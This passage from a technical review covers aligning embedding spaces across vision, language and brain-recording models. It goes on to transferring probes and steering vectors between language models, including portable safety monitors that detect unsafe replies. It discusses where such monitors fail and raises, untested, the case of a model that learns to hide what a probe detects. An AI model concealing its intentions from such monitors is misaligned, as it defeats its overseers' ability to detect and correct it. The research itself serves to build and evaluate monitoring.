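| Map from images to text | Flickr | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Linear | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

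The linear map does slightly better than the rotation on the dataset used to fit it and much worse on the other. This is good evidence that a rotation captures the part of the relation that generalises, though the rotation may also benefit from being less able to fit peculiarities of Flickr. After the rotation, an image and its own caption still had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees, so the two spaces do not nearly coincide.

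### ASIF: captioned pictures as anchors

Relative representations don't require fitting a rotation, because captioned images can serve directly as parallel anchors. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) used this to turn a vision model and a language model into a substitute for CLIP without training either. The method chooses the best caption for a new image as follows.

1. Embed a collection of captioned pictures, with the vision model for the pictures and the language model for the captions.
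2. List the new image's similarities to all the pictures, and each candidate caption's similarities to all the stored captions.
3. In each list, keep the 800 largest similarities and set the rest to zero.
4. Raise the remaining similarities to the eighth power and scale the list to length 1.
5. Choose the candidate whose list is most similar to the image's.

The third and fourth steps matter a lot because, with 1.6 million anchors, almost every stored picture is irrelevant to the new image, and many small, noisy similarities can outweigh the few informative ones. Raising the similarities to the eighth power then gives more weight to the closest anchors. A similarity of 0.9 is 1.5 times as large as one of 0.6, but its eighth power is about 26 times as large.

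These steps also make the method less dependent on an exact match between angles. It relies on an image's nearest pictures having captions close to the image's own caption, not on how the models place distant items. Shared neighbourhoods are also the clearest similarity between the two kinds of model. Norelli and colleagues found that the raw similarities worked to some extent, but keeping only a small fraction of them was always crucial.

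ASIF was tested on zero-shot classification, in which each class has a written caption and the model picks the one that best fits the image. LiT, which appears in the table, keeps a pretrained vision model fixed and trains only a text encoder to match it. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

| Method | Image–text pairs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6 | 68.7 | 88.9 |
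| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3 | – | – |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9 | – | – |
| ASIF, vision model trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9 | 50.2 | 81.5 |
| ASIF, vision model trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0 | 46.5 | 74.7 |

ASIF is less accurate than the best CLIP model but uses 250 times fewer image-text pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates ASIF's advantage, because its two encoders had already been trained on large collections of images and text, while CLIP's started from scratch. LiT is a fairer comparison because it also starts from a pretrained vision model, and it was more accurate than ASIF with about six times as many pairs.

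Users can change ASIF in seconds. Deleting a captioned picture removes all its influence except anything the encoders learned from it in their own training, whereas CLIP would need retraining or a special unlearning method. Users can also trace each decision to at most 800 stored pairs. However, ASIF has to keep all the embeddings in memory and compare every new input with them. Norelli and colleagues report that their unoptimised version took less than twice as long as CLIP, and they do not recommend ASIF as a general replacement for CLIP.

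### Learning the anchors

A randomly collected picture may not be a good anchor, and a single embedding of a whole picture mixes everything in it. *ReLATE*, by Kim, Hong and Park, addresses both problems. It gives each modality its own list of randomly initialized anchor vectors and, keeping the encoders frozen, trains these vectors so that the relative representations of matching images and captions become similar.

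The method also computes similarities for parts of the input before combining them. If $s_{uj}$ is the cosine similarity between token $u$ (an image patch or a piece of text) and anchor $j$, then entry $j$ of the relative representation is

$$r_j = \sum_u w_{uj}\,s_{uj}, \qquad w_{uj} = \frac{\exp(s_{uj}/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(s_{vj}/\tau)}.$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the tokens most similar to the anchor. Suppose a photograph has two patches, a dog and a beach, whose similarities to some anchor are 0.8 and 0.2. With $\tau = 0.1$, the entry is 0.80 and the beach has almost no effect on it, while a plain average would be 0.50. For another anchor, most of the weight can be on the beach.

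Kim, Hong and Park compared ReLATE with other ways of connecting frozen encoders, using the same number of pairs for each. ReLATE did best on all 13 general benchmarks, with gains of up to 13.5 percentage points in retrieval. In pathology, where captioned images are scarce, they used it to connect a specialised image encoder to a biomedical language model. The combination matched or exceeded dedicated pathology models on three classification benchmarks.

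These results are weaker evidence of shared geometry than ASIF's. When the anchors are free vectors, computing a token's similarities to them is the same as normalising the token and multiplying it by a trained matrix. Two trained matrices can correct for stretches between the spaces, so good performance doesn't require the original angles to match.

### Extending a few known pairs

With very few pairs, another option is to look for more. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023), began with 15 known pairs and extended them to 300. They picked 285 further anchors at random in one space and gave each a random vector as its provisional partner in the other space. The method then repeats three steps:

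1. Compute relative representations in both spaces with the current anchors.
2. Estimate which items correspond by matching similar relative representations, using an algorithm called Sinkhorn.
3. Adjust the provisional anchors to reduce the remaining differences between matched items.

Finally, it replaces each provisional anchor with the nearest real embedding. The table gives results for one direction of each search and for a classifier trained on English reviews and applied to Spanish ones.

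| Task and score | 15 known pairs | 15 extended to 300 | 300 known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText to Word2Vec, mean reciprocal rank | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 images, large to small vision transformer, mean reciprocal rank | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Star ratings of reviews, F1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

On word embeddings, the discovered anchors did better than the true ones. This makes sense because the procedure chooses anchors that make the two sets of relative representations agree, whereas the true anchors were random words. The two sets also contained the same 20,000 words in shuffled order, so every word had a counterpart. The English and Spanish reviews are a more realistic test because they were not translations of each other. On these, the method recovered a little over half of the loss from having only 15 pairs.

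### Translating text embeddings without pairs

The arrangement of clusters can reveal a rotation between two latent spaces, which averages and covariances can't. Suppose each space has three clusters, and the similarities between them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two clusters with a similarity of 0.6 in one space must correspond to the two with 0.6 in the other, and the remaining similarities determine which is which. If all three similarities were equal, every matching would fit equally well. The similarities between classes are equal in two classifiers after neural collapse, so the classes can't be matched from the angles alone. Translation without pairs therefore requires the spaces to share a geometry irregular enough that only one matching fits well.

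*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings from one model to another without paired examples. It learns from two collections of embeddings, produced by different models from different texts. Small networks trained with four losses map both kinds of embedding into and out of a shared space.

- The adversarial loss uses additional networks that learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. The translator trains to make them indistinguishable.
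- The reconstruction loss requires an embedding to survive a trip into the common space and back to its own.
- The cycle-consistency loss requires the same of a trip to the other model's space and back.
- The vector space preservation loss penalises translations that do not keep the inner products between embeddings consistent.

A translator that swaps sport with cooking in one direction and swaps them back in the other could satisfy the first three losses if the two clusters had similar shapes. The fourth loss helps to prevent this, because a swap would usually change the clusters' similarities to everything else. In a test with one pair of models, removing either this loss or cycle consistency alone reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

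Jha and colleagues trained on a million embeddings from each model and tested the translations on new texts, comparing each translation against 8,192 candidates. Some of the models shared an underlying network, and their embeddings matched well even without translation. Between models with different underlying networks, the right embedding ranked first 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, the range was 1% to 60%. Scores for translations to and from CLIP's text embeddings ranged from 0% to 72%.

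Training was unstable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the data, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several initialisations, but someone with no pairs to check against would need another way to recognise a successful run.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial training with a few geometric steps. It clusters each model's embeddings, then matches the cluster centres across the two models so that the similarities between centres in one model agree as closely as possible with those in the other. The matched centres serve as anchors. The method then pairs each embedding from the first model with the average of the second model's embeddings whose relative representations are closest to its own, and fits a first rotation to these approximate pairs by Procrustes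 alignment. Further rounds of matching and fitting refine the rotation.

Dar reports that this method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million, and it runs on an ordinary processor. The final map is a weighted average of orthogonal matrices, so it is close to a rotation. Its success is better evidence that text models share angles than vec2vec's success, because vec2vec's flexible networks could have learned a more complicated map.

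A later comparison in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) confirms that mini-vec2vec is more reliable than vec2vec. Across ten pairs of text models, the average share of candidates that ranked ahead of the true match was 0.41 for vec2vec and 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec, where 0 is perfect translation and 0.5 is guessing.

With this kind of translation, anyone who obtains a database of embeddings may also be able to infer sensitive information about the original texts, even without access to the model that produced the embeddings.

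### From text to images without pairs

Schnaus and colleagues extended the approach to images and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, repeatedly clusters both spaces and matches the cluster centres to maximise CKA. It then alternates between matching individual items and refitting a single orthogonal map. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models on COCO, an average of 15% of candidates ranked ahead of the true match, compared with 22% for mini-vec2vec and 0.06% for CLIP. Vec2vec generally performed close to chance.

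GeoWarP works even when the data contains no captions of the same pictures. When the images came from COCO and the captions from another dataset, the average rose only to 24%. Without any pairs, the aligned models also classified CIFAR-10 images with an average accuracy of 47%, compared with 10% for guessing. The method usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption, as one might expect from models that share mainly coarse structure.

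A few pairs improve the result much further. With DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, GeoWarP's error given up to 20 pairs was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. Most of the competitors, which included ASIF and a directly fitted rotation, needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none. At 1,000 pairs, the directly fitted rotation did nearly as well as GeoWarP.

Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP unchanged with their own text encoders and DINOv2. The table shows how the training objective affects alignment without pairs.

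| Text encoder | Candidates ahead of the true match | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet-100, right class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 1.8% | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| JEPA, corrupted copies of one text | 2.6% | 78.1% | 46.7% |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 28.7% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |

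Even 1.8% is coarse, since about 730 of the 40,504 candidates rank ahead of the true match on average. The difference between the first two rows and the third suggests that the training objective matters a great deal for small models. But Qwen3-8B also learned largely by next-token prediction, so that objective doesn't prevent alignment at a larger scale.

It is hard to know in advance whether alignment without pairs will work. Across a range of scientific fields, CKA between two models explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success, but calculating CKA requires pairs. GeoWarP's own objective doesn't require pairs and can help choose among runs. In each of six tests on Flickr, Balestriero and LeCun found that the run with the best objective value was the most accurate of five.

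### Aligning recordings from different brains

Brain recordings from different people, like embeddings from separately trained networks, are hard to compare directly, because anatomy and blood supply differ from person to person. In his thesis, Maiorca applied relative representations to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which measure changes in blood flow, from eight people who had viewed photographs.

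For each person and each half of the brain, Maiorca and his collaborators trained a small network to predict a photograph's labels from a recording of that person's brain activity. They used 300 photographs that everyone had seen as anchors, representing each one by the network's internal embedding of that person's recording. They then used one person's relative representation of a photograph to search for the same photograph among another person's relative representations.

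The mean reciprocal rank ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 for different pairs of people. A score of 0.07 is what would result if the right photograph always came about fourteenth, and 0.19 if it always came about fifth. Ordinary embeddings and embeddings reduced by PCA did clearly worse, but this is a weak comparison because nothing had aligned their coordinates across people. The networks had also all learned to predict the same kind of labels, so some of the agreement may come from that shared task and not from the geometry of brain activity.

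GeoWarP needs no shared photographs as anchors, so it provides a second test. Schnaus and colleagues applied it to the same collection of brain data, aligning each person's recordings with every other person's. On average, 3.3% of candidates ranked ahead of the true match, about the same as the 3.5% for a method designed for brain data.

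## Transfer of probes and steering vectors between language models

Researchers build probes and steering vectors from a language model's internal activations. A probe detects a property, such as whether the model's reply is unsafe, and a steering vector changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations. Neither normally works in a different model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe trained on one can be applied to the other without modification. But when Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped ordinary probes between these two models, the probes did no better than chance. Researchers therefore have to collect labelled examples, choose a layer, and train and check a new probe for each new model. Much of that work would be reusable if the models' activations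 shared the same geometry.

### Two transformation rules

Probes and steering vectors both use the residual stream, a vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer. A probe for a property is a direction $w$, and its score is $w\cdot h$. Steering with a vector $v$ replaces $h$ with $h+v$.

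Suppose that a second model's residual stream is $h' = Mh$ for an invertible matrix $M$. Adding $v$ to $h$ changes $h'$ by $M(h+v) - Mh = Mv$, so the steering vector becomes $Mv$ in the second model. The probe has to keep its score, which means

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot M^{-1}h' = \big((M^{-1})^\top w\big)\cdot h'.$$

So the probe becomes $(M^{-1})^\top w$, the inverse transpose of $M$ applied to $w$.

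If $M = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and the vector (1, 1) is both the steering vector and the probe in the first model, then in the second model the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they are now 37 degrees apart. Because they transform differently, steering still raises the probe's score by the same amount, which is $(1,1)\cdot(1,1) = 2$ in the first model and $(2,1)\cdot(0.5,1) = 2$ in the second. If the probe were transformed like the steering vector, the score in the second model would rise by 5.

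The two rules agree for every vector only if $M = (M^{-1})^\top$, that is, if $M$ is orthogonal. If $M$ also rescales the whole space uniformly, they still agree on direction. Transferring probes and steering vectors can therefore test whether two models have the same angles, but only if the method can't stretch some directions more than others. A general linear map could transfer both correctly between models with very different angles, as long as each follows its own rule.

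### The best probe and the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first looked at each model separately. Let $\Delta$ be the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on texts without it, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within the two groups. They compared the directions

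$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta.$$

For large $\lambda$ this is the mean difference $\Delta$, a common choice of steering vector. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same group vary a lot.

Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness and for sentiment, probing worked best with $\lambda$ close to the average variance within the groups, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ about 10 to 300 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. To compare the vectors fairly, they adjusted the strength of each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. At these strengths, the direction near the best truthfulness probe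 shifted the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

The split between the two directions matches the transformation rules. If $h' = Mh$, the second model has $\Delta' = M\Delta$ and $\Sigma' = M\Sigma M^\top$, so

$$\Sigma'^{-1}\Delta' = (M^{-1})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}M^{-1}M\Delta = (M^{-1})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta.$$

The mean difference follows the steering rule, and the covariance-adjusted direction follows the probe rule.

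The three models have different widths, so no invertible $M$ connects them. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a separate linear map in each direction by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They moved steering vectors with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map. As a control, they also moved probes with an orthogonal map from Procrustes alignment. The table gives the range of performance over six ordered pairs of models and two properties, relative to the target model's own probe (AUROC above chance) or its own mean difference (steering effect).

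| Tool | How they moved it | Share of the target's own performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe rule | 81% to 91% |
| Probe | Steering rule | −10% to 87% |
| Probe | Orthogonal map | 57% to 95% |
| Mean difference | Steering rule | 44% to 93% |
| Mean difference | Probe rule | −13% to 85% |

The orthogonal map did about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred to Gemma. For most of these probes, then, a general linear map adds little over a rotation. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the orthogonal map, so their results don't show whether a rotation is also enough for steering vectors.

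Probes moved by the steering rule failed in Gemma, with shares from −10% to 17%. Gemma's own mean differences are also poor probes, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, because much of their length lies along directions unrelated to the property. The forward map into Gemma probably adds components along these same directions to every vector. These components do little harm to steering but dominate a probe's score.

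Probes kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors did in 11 of the 12 cases, but this overstates their advantage because AUROC is compressed near its maximum of 1. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and were ahead in nine cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models.

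Successful steering also does not prove that two directions match. The sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma from the other two models were almost perpendicular to Gemma's own vector (cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02), yet had about 70% of its effect.

### Trained maps within a model family

Models in the same family, which differ in size but share their training data, should be easier to connect. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if the two did not undo each other. When such a map carried the output of GPT-2 small's early layers into GPT-2 Medium's later layers, the combined model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone (a loss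 of 3.08 against 3.07) but worse than GPT-2 Medium (2.77).

Probes moved well. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained there.

Chen and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 to reply in other languages. Each steering vector was the difference between average activations on text in the target language and on English text. The table shows the percentage of 163 prompts that the model answered in the target language. Without steering, this percentage was never above 1%.

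| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |

Steering transferred almost perfectly for German and hardly at all for Czech. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the larger model's own vector did far worse than the one transferred from the smaller model. A model's own vector is therefore not always an upper limit on how well a transferred vector can steer it.

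Transfer was generally better for languages that are common in web text. Chen and colleagues trained the maps on OpenWebText, which is overwhelmingly English, so the maps may never have learned the directions for rarer languages such as Czech. In that case the failures are weak evidence that the two models represent those languages differently. Steering vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which don't occur in ordinary web text.

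Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many interpretable features, can also be transferred. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back, so the transfer needs both transformation rules. The Gemma autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in the smaller model and 42% after transfer to the larger one. Still, on Pythia, training from a transferred autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch to reach the same high accuracy.

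### Geometry of the vocabulary

A language model has two vectors for each token. The input embedding starts the residual stream, and the output vector's inner product with the final residual stream is the token's score. Some models use one vector for both. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the same 20,000 tokens in several models of a family, then correlated the resulting tables.

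The correlations were high for most pairs of GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, even though their widths differ, but low for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output embeddings, and the correlations were low for the input embeddings but high for the output embeddings. Lee and colleagues could not explain these exceptions. They compared models only within a family, where the tokens are the same and the training data presumably overlap heavily.

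They then fitted a linear map on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors from the inner layers of one model to another. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 changed the 8B version's answers to two-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal, survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In most cases the effect resembled that of the 8B model's own vectors.

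According to the transformation rules, this method uses the wrong map. The output vectors act on the residual stream through inner products, so they transform as probes do. A map fitted on them estimates $(M^{-1})^\top$, but steering vectors transform by $M$. The method's success therefore suggests that $M$ is close to a rotation within these families. This is only weak evidence, because steering can work even with the wrong rule. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, vectors moved by the probe rule sometimes kept up to 85% of the target's effect.

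### Vectors from Jacobians

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests more directly whether a rotation is enough. The Jacobian from one layer to the last is a matrix of how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate at the earlier layer changes slightly. Let $J$ be its average over many texts. A word with output vector $u$ then gets the vector

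$$v = J^\top u$$

at the earlier layer. For small changes, this is the direction that most increases the word's score.

These vectors are useful for steering but transform as probes do, so the angles between them would be arbitrary if the residual stream had full gauge freedom. Most current language models lack this freedom because each layer divides the residual stream by its length before using it. If a matrix $M$ is applied to the residual stream $h$, the layer's input changes from $h/\|h\|$ to $Mh/\|Mh\|$. A fixed matrix in the layer can undo this for every $h$ only if $\|Mh\|/\|h\|$ is constant, so $M$ must be an orthogonal matrix times a scalar. Stretching some directions more than others would therefore change what the model computes. This makes the angles within one model meaningful, but it gives no reason to expect two models to have the same angles.

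The paper compares 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For late layers, the CKA between the cosine similarities of two models' word vectors averaged 0.78 across families. It was 0.64 for the output vectors alone, so the intermediate layers add to the agreement.

The steering test uses one rotation per pair of models, fitted on 6,000 words, to move the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and should increase the likelihood of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The test measures success by the rank correlation, over about 2,500 other words, between these side effects for the moved vector and for the receiving model's own vector.

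| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with separate rescaling by each model's covariance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation reaches 92% of the best linear map's score. Rescaling each space by its own covariance, much as whitening does, almost closes the gap, so most of the gap comes from stretching. These results are for transfer between models from different families, so they are stronger evidence than results from different sizes of a single model.

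The same method also works between language and vision models. One test took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a version of Llama trained only on text. The vector was rotated and added to the image patches of a dog photograph inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, which led the model to identify an elephant. When this kind of swap was made in one half of a picture of two dogs, the model identified the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. In the image generator SDXL, rotated vectors made the new object appear in 55% of images, compared with 66% for the best linear map and 89% for SDXL's own vectors.

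Qwen3-VL and SDXL both trained on images paired with text, which may have given them a geometry similar to that of language models. To avoid this, the paper also tests 19 image classifiers that learned 1,000 classes without text. Rotated word vectors raised the score of the right class in all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model, but on average by only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of the increase went equally to related classes. The best linear map reached only 27%, so the restriction to rotations is not the main limit. Image models trained without class labels, such as DINOv2, showed no such agreement with language models.

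### Probes on relative representations

All these methods except the simplest reuse of a probe require a map between each pair of models. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by training an "anchored probe" on a relative representation, which consists of the angles between an example's activation and those of 300 or 600 anchor texts. Using the probe on a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, but no labels or retraining.

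Bakker and Louizos made two versions. The per-layer version computes the angles at one layer, so it needs a comparable layer in the other model, and they used the one at the same relative depth. The whole-network version first joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. They don't rescale the layers before joining them, so the layers whose activations have the largest norms affect the angles most. Per-layer probes were not consistently better, even when they chose the layer using validation data, so they made the whole-network version the default.

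The tests covered three kinds of monitoring:

- **Trivia.** The probe reads the last position of a multiple-choice question and predicts either the option the model is about to choose or the correct option.
- **Safety.** The model replies to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two datasets with many harmful requests. The probe predicts whether another model, Llama Guard, would label the reply unsafe.
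- **Mathematics.** After 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The first two tests used six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model served in turn as the target. The direct transfer score is the average over probes from all the other models. For calibrated transfer, Bakker and Louizos first select the probe that works best on the other source models, without using labels from the target. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, and the trivia scores are for predicting the correct option.

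| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, calibrated transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| MMLU, two options | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| SciQ, two options | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 85.5 | 84.1 | 76.9 |
| MMLU, four options | 93.4 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| SciQ, four options | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
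| Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Anchored probes lose little performance within one model, although their inputs contain far fewer numbers. After transfer, they keep an average of 85% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, depending on the kind of task. Calibration raised the mathematics score from 75.2 to 78.0 and the four-option TruthfulQA score from 73.5 to 76.9, but changed scores on the two-option trivia tests by less than a point.

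The trivia results are easier to achieve than they look, because a probe can find many correct answers by detecting which option the model is about to choose. Probes that predict this choice transfer almost perfectly, scoring at least 98. The models answer about 96% of the two-option SciQ questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the chosen option would score about 96 at finding the correct one. On TruthfulQA, where the models are right 69% of the time, it would score about 69, not far below the actual score of 73.1.

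This may also explain the clearest failure on trivia. On two-option TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although that model's own probe worked well. The model was the least accurate of the six on these questions, so the option it chose was a poor indicator of the true one. Bakker and Louizos found that probes generally transferred better to more accurate models. On MMLU questions, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 94.8, close to the 96.0 of the larger model's own probe, but probes moved in the other direction were near chance.

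They also hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in another, then matched them using only the distances between anchors. This matched only 20.7% of the anchors correctly, yet the safety probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC. Similar anchors are evidently interchangeable. This makes the method robust, but it also means that transfer can succeed without equal angles, as long as the anchors are arranged in roughly the same way in both models.

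### Models from other families

Bakker and Louizos then applied probes from the original models to model families that had not been used to choose the probes. In the mathematics group, only GPT-OSS was new, because OLMo and Gemma were already included.

| Task | Original models | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, correct option | 89.6 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| BeaverTails | 86.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
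| Toxic-chat | 83.6 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 78.0 | – | – | 52.4 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because the new models gave unsafe replies to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, which leaves about two to ten unsafe examples in a test set of 200. Toxic-chat had about twenty unsafe examples, so the lower scores for Gemma and GPT-OSS on that dataset are harder to dismiss as noise.

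Probes from other models did not transfer to GPT-OSS on mathematics. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 79, so the information was present. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which means it sends each token through only some of its parts. Its training also differed from that of the other models, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

### What a safety monitor would need

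AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If all the angles in a new model are slightly larger, every score may shift by the same amount, which changes how often the alarm sounds but not the ranking. Bakker and Louizos also report recall, the share of positive cases detected, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10% on the target model. Setting that rate requires labels from the target model, so neither measure shows whether a threshold from the original model would work on the new one. Recall fell more than AUROC after transfer, especially for safety and two-option TruthfulQA, where it was only 34%.

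Users may also send a new model different kinds of prompts. Changing the model and moving from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat at the same time gave an AUROC of 65.1, compared with 79.6 when moving from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails. The conversations in Toxic-chat come from real users and lie further from the BeaverTails anchors, so anchors with better coverage might help.

Results are more encouraging for updates to a single model. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples that included refusals. Anchored probes that combined activations from six layers, rather than the whole network, held up better than ordinary probes. But these updates were much smaller than the change from one generation of models to the next.

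The safety labels came from Llama Guard, which classifies the text of a prompt and reply. A developer could run such a classifier directly, so a probe's main advantage here is that it needs less computation. Probes would matter more for properties that the text doesn't reveal, such as an intention to deceive. None of these experiments tests whether a probe for deception transfers, or whether any probe transfers to a model that has learned to hide what the probe detects. Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for behaviours such as corrigibility, but only between models of one family, and they measured answers to two-choice questions.

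Bakker and Louizos leave it to future work to predict from unlabelled data when a transfer will fail. Until someone can, a developer who moves a monitor to a new model still needs some labelled examples from that model to check the monitor, though probably fewer than it would take to train a new monitor.
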